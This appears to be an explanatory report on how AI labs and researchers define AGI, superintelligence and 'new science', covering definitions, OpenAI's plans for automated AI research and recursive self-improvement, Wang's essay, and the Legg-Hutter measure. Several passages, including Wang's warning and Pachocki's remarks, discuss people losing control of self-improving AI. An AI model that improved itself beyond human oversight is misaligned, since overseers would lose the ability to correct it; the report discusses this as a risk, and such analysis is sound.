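# From artificial general intelligence to superintelligence: how AI labs frame the transition, and when AI is expected to invent new science

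## What is meant by AGI, superintelligence and new science

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that matches people at most intellectual work, unlike one that only plays chess or predicts the shapes of proteins. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a system that far exceeds people at nearly all of that work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both now describe superintelligence as the stage after AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the start of 2025 that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people manage alone. Time magazine interpreted Altman as using this ability to distinguish superintelligence from AGI. But OpenAI had earlier listed help with new scientific knowledge among the benefits of AGI itself.

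Much of the argument about how soon AI will reach AGI or superintelligence, or invent new science, is about what those terms mean. AGI has no agreed definition, as Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), and many of the proposed definitions come from companies with AI systems to sell. Most of the disagreement is over which people a machine has to match or beat, and at which tasks.

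### Superintelligence, the older idea

The idea of superintelligence is about thirty years older than the term AGI. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which starts from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Vernor Vinge later quoted this definition at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, he concluded, provided that it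 is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Taken literally, this definition is very demanding. A machine that outperformed every physicist and every poet, but was worse than one good diplomat at sensing the mood of a meeting, would not be ultraintelligent. But the argument only requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and it could be mediocre at many other things.

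The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition was slightly less demanding. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) requires a machine that is far cleverer than the best human brains in nearly all fields, and it counts social skills, wisdom and creative work in science among them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term popular. As quoted in Time, it defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in nearly every domain that matters to people. This definition omits the word "best", so it doesn't specify which humans he means.

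In 1998 Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They do things no individual can do, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a conversation in real time with "the scientific community". By 2014 he accepted that some groups could qualify. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, the book distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what a human does, only faster; collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together; and quality superintelligence, which can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't.

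### AGI, by contract and by percentile

The term AGI dates from a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technologies, according to *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists in the early 2000s, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

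The most often quoted definition is probably the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only equals people fails this test, and so does one that needs constant supervision. The definition leaves out unpaid work but covers paid physical work such as plumbing, so a strict reading could require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. The charter does not specify how to measure "most". Fletcher and Khan report a more specific threshold from Ben Mann, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who proposes calling AI "transformative" once employers would unknowingly hire it for half of all jobs, weighted by the money in them.

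OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans". Under its agreement with Microsoft, as Time described it from press reports, a system would qualify as AGI once it could generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, $100 billion at the time, and Microsoft would then lose access to OpenAI's models. Fletcher and Khan observe that such a threshold may give both companies a reason to postpone the declaration or keep it vague. Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as "like a moment in time", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Altman's *Our principles* (2026) keeps AGI in the company's mission without defining it, and also mentions superintelligence and the "discovery of new science".

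Morris and colleagues tried to replace the single threshold with a series of levels. They grade a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works internally or whether it has been deployed, and they exclude physical tasks. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person, and they place the chatbots of 2023 at this level. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI the 90th and an "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. The top level, ASI, is a general system that outperforms all humans.

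The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question. For written English, the pool is people who are literate and fluent in English. For organic chemistry, it would be people who can do organic chemistry, so the median there is an ordinary chemist. This makes Competent AGI harder to reach than it sounds. Morris and colleagues think that level fits most of the older definitions, including Legg's, while OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional, so two people who say "AGI" can mean systems two levels apart.

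The ladder has no agreed set of tasks for testing a system, as Morris and colleagues said in 2023. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, still describes a lack of empirical grounding and proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for such tests.

### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg, 2026) gives the most exacting of these definitions of superintelligence. It sets a low bar for AGI, which it defines as a system about as intelligent as a single median human on most cognitive tasks. The paper equates this with Competent AGI, which isn't quite right, because the median adult falls well short of the median practitioner in any skill that most adults lack.

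One definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. The system must do this for virtually any problem in any field of human activity, and perhaps ten times faster or more. With 20,000 experts, that amounts to 200,000 working years of effort in about one year. A system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, would not qualify however good it became, because it covers only one domain.

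The date 2010 looks arbitrary, but it blocks a regress. People become more capable as their tools improve. With good enough tools they could first build an ASI and then hand it the problem, and no machine would ever count as beyond them. Freezing the tools at 2010 keeps the yardstick still. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI when a large group of humans could add nothing to its performance; they dropped this as a higher bar again, and one that invites the mistaken conclusion that people would have no role left. (Behind both of their bars stands a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages performance over all computable tasks.)

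A system could be more capable than the median human without reaching the level of a whole research field. One example is a system that equalled human experts at nearly everything and surpassed them at nothing, which Genewein and colleagues grant one could arguably call a superintelligence of a sort. Another is a system moderately better than the best individual in every field, which comes close to satisfying Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence. Because Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies working in parallel as one system, this second system might still reach the level of a research field.

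### One system, several verdicts

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) notes that Brockman was talking about how people may look back on the moment, and that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Bauschard himself called the model "proto-AGI". Australian specialists also disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). An improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. The verdicts in the last column below are interpretations of the public evidence on both versions, not official findings.

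| Definition | Compared with whom | At what | Astra, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Median of adults who have the skill | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | Arguable |
| OpenAI's charter, AGI | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not shown |
| Bostrom, superintelligence (1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | No |
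| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | No |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig used an easier test than any of these in 2023, when they argued that the language models of that year were already AGIs. Their criterion was generality, and the models could converse and work across a very wide range of subjects. Astra passes this test easily. It might pass or fail the $100 billion test without any change to the model, since profits also depend on prices and costs.

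OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6.2 Astra don't show whether it meets the charter definition of AGI, because they compare it with other models or with a perfect score rather than with people. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional assignments. On another test, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts.

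Whether Astra qualifies as Competent AGI is the hardest to judge. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for clarification among the abilities a general system must have, and Astra seems to be weak at this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, though he says that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. The same piece quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the model surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". He may well be right, but the model still wouldn't qualify as superintelligence, because all the definitions require this in nearly every domain.

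### Three grades of new science

"New science" is no better defined than AGI. The phrase covers different kinds of achievement, and people often offer evidence for one kind as evidence for another, which causes much confusion. This report uses three grades to separate them, for convenience, though this is not an established classification in the literature.

The first grade is the *posed-problem solution*, an answer to a question that people had already stated precisely. For example, Pierre de Fermat wrote down his "last theorem" around 1637, so mathematicians knew what a proof would have to establish long before Andrew Wiles published one in 1995.

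An *empirical discovery* is a new claim about the world that experiment or observation confirms. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most stomach ulcers, which doctors then blamed largely on stress and acid. Reasoning from the textbooks could not have settled the question. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed gastritis, and trials later showed that antibiotics cure ulcers.

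The third grade, *conceptual invention*, is a new concept, theory or question that changes what a field studies. For example, Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication gave engineers a measure of information, the bit, which let them ask for the first time how much information a given noisy channel can carry without error.

The grades overlap, because Wiles's proof of Fermat's theorem changed number theory by its methods as well as its result. They are also not ranked by difficulty, since the theorem defeated far more people than the ulcer question did. A more useful distinction is how an achievement is confirmed. Experts or a computer can check a proof, while a discovery has to be tested in the laboratory or the clinic. No test exists for a new concept, and it may take decades of work in a field to show that the concept was worth having. Claims that AI has reached the third grade will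 therefore take the longest to settle.

### Four terms of the debate

**Effective compute** is computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency. At the yearly rates Genewein and colleagues take from the past decade, spending on chips grows by a factor of 2.5, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, and better algorithms need a third of the computation to reach the same result. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.5 × 3, or 11.25, each year, which they round down to ten. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply it by ten billion. Each factor is uncertain and the errors multiply. For example, one estimate they cite puts the gain from algorithms at six times a year, which would double the yearly growth factor. Effective compute also measures the resources that go into AI, not the abilities that result. If each further step in ability takes ten times the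 effective compute of the last, tenfold growth every year produces one step a year.

**Recursive self-improvement** is AI contributing to AI research, which yields better AI, which contributes more. It is a modern version of Good's argument, and it ranges from models producing training data for their successors, which Genewein and colleagues say is plausibly happening already, to research done entirely without people. Under exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to the level already reached, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, for example twelve months, then six, then three. Those times add up to twenty-four months, at which point ability becomes infinite on paper. This is hyperbolic growth, and the infinite point is the "singularity" in the strict sense. No physical process does this. Training runs and experiments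 take time, chips and electricity, and Genewein and colleagues expect such constraints to bend the curve into an S eventually, though nobody knows at what point.

**Time horizon** measures how long a task an AI model can complete, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known figures. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the testers record how long each one takes. The model then attempts the same tasks. It fails more often as the tasks get longer, so the testers fit a curve to its success rate and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A four-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model may need only minutes. The same model has a shorter horizon if the required success rate is 80%, and a horizon measured on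 programming tasks may not hold for laboratory work.

**Formal verification** means having a computer check every step of a proof. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, usually Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved. Barring a bug in the kernel, acceptance guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. This is especially useful when AI systems produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Acceptance does not guarantee that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. A person still has to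 read the statement and its underlying definitions, and check that the proof uses no extra axioms. Formal verification also does not assess whether a theorem is new, interesting or instructive, and this applies equally to the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis released on 20 November 2026.

### The positions

In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. In this view, automated research is the route from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues see a continuum with several routes along it, including automated research. Some sceptics deny that crossing any threshold would change everything at once. Others doubt that systems trained on human concepts can form fundamentally new ones from raw data, a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier and list among the possible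 obstacles. They all disagree about which of the three grades AI has reached so far and whether its work on AI research is already speeding that research up. They also disagree about whether success in mathematics will carry over to sciences that have to wait for experiments, and how reliable the projected dates are.

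## The view that automated research leads from AGI to superintelligence

OpenAI earlier gave automated research a less central place. In 2023, according to Time, it called the first AGI a point on a continuum of intelligence and warned of the harm that a superintelligence further along could do. In July 2024 it showed its staff a five-level scale for AI, which Bloomberg reported the same week. The levels are chatbots, which hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools; agents, which work for days on a user's behalf; innovators, which come up with new inventions; and organizations, which do the work of a whole company. At the time, OpenAI placed its own systems on the first level, close to the second.

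The scale places invention above action, which implies that a system would learn to work alone before it learned to discover anything. But by autumn 2026, language models had answered mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for generations, while OpenAI's agents still needed a person to step in on many tasks that fit into one working day. None of the five levels is called AGI or superintelligence, so the scale also doesn't define where one ends and the other begins.

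In a January 2025 post called "Reflections", Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. A month earlier, according to Time, he had guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with "a long continuation" from there to superintelligence. The two statements are consistent, because if AGI arrives and life goes on much as before, the great benefits OpenAI had promised from AGI, including new science, have to come from something later.

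In his next essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman described how superintelligence would come about. He wrote that the takeoff had started, and that perhaps nothing about advanced AI matters as much as its use to speed up AI research. If researchers could do ten years of work in a year or a month, he argued, the rate of progress would obviously be different. He called the tools of 2025 a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement (RSI), since people still did the improving. By September 2026 OpenAI was writing so much about RSI that the programmer Simon Willison, commenting on two OpenAI essays from the same day, wrote on his blog, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison 2026).

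### Altman's rate-of-progress test

Altman has also said he would recognize superintelligence by the pace of the world's scientific progress, which would be three or ten times what it was before.

This test looks only at a machine's results, which avoids arguments about whether it has a mind. But nobody has an agreed measure of the rate of scientific progress. Papers are the easiest thing to count, but their number is also the easiest to inflate. According to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*, OpenAI released 377 AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026. A simple count of results would give a minor lemma the same weight as a landmark theorem. New medicines would be a better measure of what people want from science, but trials take years, so a superintelligence could exist long before it passed the test.

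A system that is not superintelligent could also pass the test. Suppose a cheap system did the routine data analysis for every laboratory in the world, no better than a good technician but without ever stopping. Some fields might well triple their output, but the system would not meet any of the usual definitions of superintelligence. At a conference in June 2025, Altman said that a system that quadrupled the rate of discovery would satisfy any test for AGI he could imagine. That is a larger gain than the threefold increase he treated as a sign of superintelligence. He was speaking loosely both times, and the numbers are better understood as "a lot faster" than as thresholds.

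### From research intern to automated researcher

The argument for automated research begins with work that agents already do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term "research intern" for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. OpenAI has built one, by its own measurements. Its next target is an "automated AI researcher" that would make repeated improvements possible by working "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend).

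The two differ in who decides what to do. An intern gets a task that somebody has already defined, such as training a small model with five different settings and reporting which one worked. A researcher has to choose the experiment, notice when a result looks odd, and abandon the project if it isn't making progress. OpenAI does not say how closely people would supervise the researcher, which could mean anything from approving every experiment to reading a monthly report. Other writers usually mean a system that needs no human direction, so OpenAI could announce an automated AI researcher that they would still call an assistant.

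Once a system can run whole projects, the labs expect recursive self-improvement to begin in earnest, with each model finding better ways to train the next. How much this helps depends on how a model's intelligence grows with the resources used to build it. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that intelligence "roughly equals the log" of those resources. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes this line to attack it. If each step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last, no company can pay for many steps by buying chips alone. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation achieves the same step for only the cost of the research. Altman added that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last, which is why he expected investment to continue.

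Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees automated research as an extension of scaling. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in AI comes mainly from more computing power, and that new algorithms are discoveries made along the way, usually by the people with the most computing power for experiments. Today a lab needs human researchers to turn computing power into better models. With automated research, AI researchers running on the lab's chips would do this work and go on to design better chips. Pachocki has "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could carry into recursive self-improvement. He bases this on internal results that the essay does not describe, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

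Two months later, Pachocki (2026) gave some evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, publishing OpenAI's internal figures on how well its models predict text and code. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures convert as follows.

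| Loss on OpenAI's main test set | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports at that point |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.70 to 0.68 (expected) | 2.0 | Unknown |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports these losses and describes a similar jump in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could go the same way. Simple ideas in that field have often gone unnoticed for years, and a model that crossed the right threshold might find many of them at once, possibly as soon as 2027.

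The table shows that a small gain in prediction can come with a large change in ability. It is weaker evidence about which ability comes next. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance that conversation or mathematics would appear where they did, and that OpenAI does not know what will appear below 0.70 and may not be testing for it. The pattern makes some unexpected ability likely, but it gives no particular reason to think that this will be good judgement about which experiments to run.

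The last step in the argument is from automated AI research to progress in other sciences, and OpenAI says the least about it. Pachocki lists three priorities in a deliberate order: build the automated AI researcher, deliver scientific progress and economic growth, and give everyone a "personal AGI". He says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on that but has chosen not to, because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. If progress continues, he expects machine self-improvement to be "at the very core" of future scientific discovery, so on this plan a field such as cancer research benefits most if OpenAI first builds AI that can improve itself.

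OpenAI has serious reservations about this. As agents take over more of the work, it expects the tasks they do worst to take up more of its researchers' time and slow everything else. People still choose the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. The company also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that its reasons for automating research don't make rapid self-improvement desirable. Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

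Pachocki gives two reasons for pursuing self-improvement despite the worries about it. Defenders will need capable AI against other people's dangerous AI, and working on self-improvement is the only way to stay at the frontier. The second reason is about competition, and every lab can give it. It explains why a company worried about self-improvement works on it anyway, but it would lose most of its force if the labs agreed to slow down together, which Pachocki also wants.

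### Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called it imprecise, with a lot of science-fiction baggage and hype, and proposed "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote employee would and to work alone for hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

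The image leaves almost no gap between AGI and superintelligence. No citizen of the country has to be cleverer than the cleverest person, but their combined speed and numbers might still meet even Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which counts the copies as one system. A sceptic who doubts that machines will ever think thoughts beyond human reach can still accept that a million tireless Nobel laureates would transform research.

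Amodei thought there would be limits on what the geniuses could do. He used the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when experiments, data or human institutions limit the pace of progress, and he applied this to biology at length. In his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he sets out to map the risks of the same technology and to begin a plan to counter them.

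Meta has described its goal since July 2025 as "personal superintelligence". In a letter that month, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had begun to see its systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight. He said others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work, whereas Meta would give each person one to pursue their own aims. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 to expect "a big year" for delivering personal superintelligence. Meta's plan differs less from OpenAI's than his letter suggests, because OpenAI also promises everyone a personal AGI. Both companies have to build the technology before they can distribute it, and Zuckerberg says little in the letter about how Meta would build it differently.

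In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, two Meta researchers, Weston and Foerster (2025), propose a different way to build superintelligence. They call self-improving AI dangerous and possibly slow to achieve, and would instead train AI specifically to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, so that both improve. This "co-improvement" would keep people involved because the system's purpose is to work with them. It should also be easier to reach in the near term, since it doesn't require AI that can work without human judgement. But if the models become much faster and more capable than their human partners, working with people would slow the research, and a competitor that left them out would move ahead.

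Microsoft's version differs most from the others. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wants very advanced systems that always serve people, work within set limits, and tend to specialize in one domain. Medical diagnosis was one of his main examples. A machine that surpasses every doctor at diagnosis and does nothing else would not meet the usual definitions of superintelligence, just as AlphaFold does not. Suleyman has a good reason to use the word more broadly, because people can contain a specialist more easily than a general system with a great deal of autonomy. His plan doesn't assume that one self-improving system will go on to do all the sciences, so each science would need its own system.

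### Wang's essay

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is arriving". Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Wang called the proof the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment. He grew up in Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bomb, and he wrote that many physicists would consider the bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. CzechCrunch noted that he named neither Alpöge nor Anthropic, whose model did the decisive work. Meta's own models trail the competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

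Wang's argument starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary-school students. He holds that those problems demand more sheer intellect than the daily work of most engineers and business people. The models of 2024 still could not do that work because, in his view, they lacked context, specialist knowledge and practical skills, not intelligence. In the next two years the labs supplied much of what was missing, and the models became strong at programming, cybersecurity and general office tasks.

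Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports his claim that the hardest problems in nearly every other field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis. He concludes that the models already have the intelligence to solve them. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He argues that AI research is also less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so the models will be able to automate all of it, become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves", and speed up research in biology, weapons and economics.

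Wang ends the essay by warning that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He criticizes what he calls "lazy thinking" in the industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining problem is making it safe. He writes that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the whole industry will probably have to leave its default path.

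The claims that superintelligence is arriving and that it is not inevitable are compatible if the first is a forecast of what happens when the labs carry on as they are, and the second means that they could do otherwise. Borretti (2026) had made a similar complaint in *On Inevitability* in August, arguing that the belief in inevitability is false and causes much bad discussion. The belief is convenient for a lab because if someone will build superintelligence whatever happens, nobody in particular is responsible for building it.

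Wang was vague about what should change. After criticism, he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months and to Zuckerberg's call for all labs to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving people rather than on self-improvement, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). With Meta's budget, the remainder could still fund a great deal of research. Pachocki's proposal of the same day was more specific. Developers would commit not to train models past a common limit, based partly on perplexity, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman endorsed the idea, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

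### From the hardest problem to the others

Wang's conclusion follows if all problems lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that anyone who can solve the hardest ones can also solve the easier ones. People judge each other this way and are often right. A Fields Medal winner, for example, could probably learn accounting. But the rule comes from experience with people, and it doesn't always hold for computers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but for more than ten years afterwards no computer could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, which a small child can do easily.

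The Riemann hypothesis is considered hard because people failed to prove it for 167 years, so its reputation reflects how hard it is for people. The new proof runs to about 17 million lines of computer code, CzechCrunch reports, and nobody can yet explain in ordinary terms why the theorem is true. Formal proofs are always much longer than written ones, so the length alone doesn't show that the idea behind it is too hard for a person. But a machine can keep track of an argument too long for any human reader to follow, so some problems that are very hard for people may require only a long argument from a machine. Pachocki, who agrees with Wang about where things are heading, says that the intelligence of these models is "not directly comparable" to human intelligence, and that present methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

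The essay in Notes from the Circus goes further, arguing that no one has justified treating intelligence as a quantity at all. The case against Wang does not depend on this claim, which is probably too strong to defend. Abilities can be separate and still improve together. Models that got better at contest mathematics also got better at programming, so Wang's precedent deserves some weight. But it is a single case, and a favourable one, because a programmer can run code and see within seconds whether it works. A model can learn from millions of such tests in a way that it cannot learn from millions of court cases or clinical trials.

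Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, drew a narrower conclusion from the same proof. He expects the methods behind it to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem to watch, in response to the suspicion that AI's earlier results came only from famous problems that happened to suit it.

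Yudkowsky's version is better founded than Wang's, because it says which problems AI should be able to solve and why. It also makes AI research a more plausible next case than biology or economics, since an agent can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. This test is still slower than checking a proof, because ideas that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, and a full-sized training run takes months and a large share of a company's chips. Much of what a lab wants from a model also has no such score. An expert quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) considers verification the real gap on the way to autonomous systems, because a machine that can't tell whether its own invention is any good may stop improving after one round. Alignment is the most worrying example of a goal without a clear score. If agents improve fastest at whatever they can measure, they could make models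 more capable much sooner than they make them trustworthy.

Wang's comparison of the atomic bomb with the Riemann hypothesis shows how much work "plumbing" can include. The bomb's physics may well have been easier, but more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory's theorists also depended on measurement. In 1944 they had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb after tests on reactor-made samples showed that the metal gave off too many stray neutrons for the design to work. Some of them had foreseen this possibility, and a cleverer team would have seen it sooner, but confirming it still required making the plutonium and measuring it.

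The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that economic growth today isn't limited by a shortage of intelligence, since people collectively have more of it than ever. He says growth depends on making real objects, and designing a better mousetrap doesn't produce one. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* grants that machines smarter than people already exist, but notes how little daily life has changed. It suggests that institutions and other frictions may be holding back effects that could still come, or that intelligence may bring diminishing returns, in which case even much smarter machines would disappoint.

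Wang could accept nearly all of this, since he lists experimentation as one of the gaps. He disagrees with the sceptics about how fast that gap can close. His evidence is that the gap in programming closed in two years, but a single trial of a cancer drug can last longer than that.

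## Google DeepMind's view of a continuum with four routes

OpenAI and Wang both expect AI to become superintelligent mainly by taking over AI research. Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat this as one of four routes in *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and revised in the autumn. They think AI could become superintelligent even if it never improved itself very quickly. The June version listed six constraints on progress, according to ypyl's *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026); the revised version lists seven. On 19 November, Genewein, the lead author, published a shorter essay, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), for the DeepMind Institute. His co-author Legg had launched the institute in September to explore the deployment of AGI. Legg said at the time that it was premature to claim anyone had built AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder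 warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

The paper's main claim is that intelligence lies on a continuum, with the median person at one point, large organizations of experts further up, and a theoretical maximum at the top. Human level has no special status on this scale, so it would be something of a coincidence if progress stopped there. The paper covers only technology. It assumes that people will solve alignment well enough, and acknowledges that this is a big assumption.

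### A measure of intelligence and its upper limit

Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the paper's authors, proposed a general measure of intelligence in 2007. Roughly speaking, it is an agent's average score over every task that a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. As a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen so far.
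- μ is one environment, such as a game of chess or a simulated factory, including the rewards it gives.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ is the agent's score, which also lies between 0 and 1.

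Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments and the first was two bits simpler, so it counted four times as much. An agent that earned 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second would score 4 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.8 on this relative scale. An agent that earned 0.5 and 1.0 would score 3.0, even though its unweighted average is higher.

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives the simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the long run. It explores when doing so is likely to increase later rewards, and stops exploring when it has learned enough. No other agent has a higher weighted average across all the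 environments, though some can do better than AIXI in particular ones.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Simplified versions can run in principle if they only consider programs up to a certain length, but each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try. If a decade of growth multiplied computing power by ten billion, a brute-force search could handle programs only 33 bits longer, or about four letters of text.

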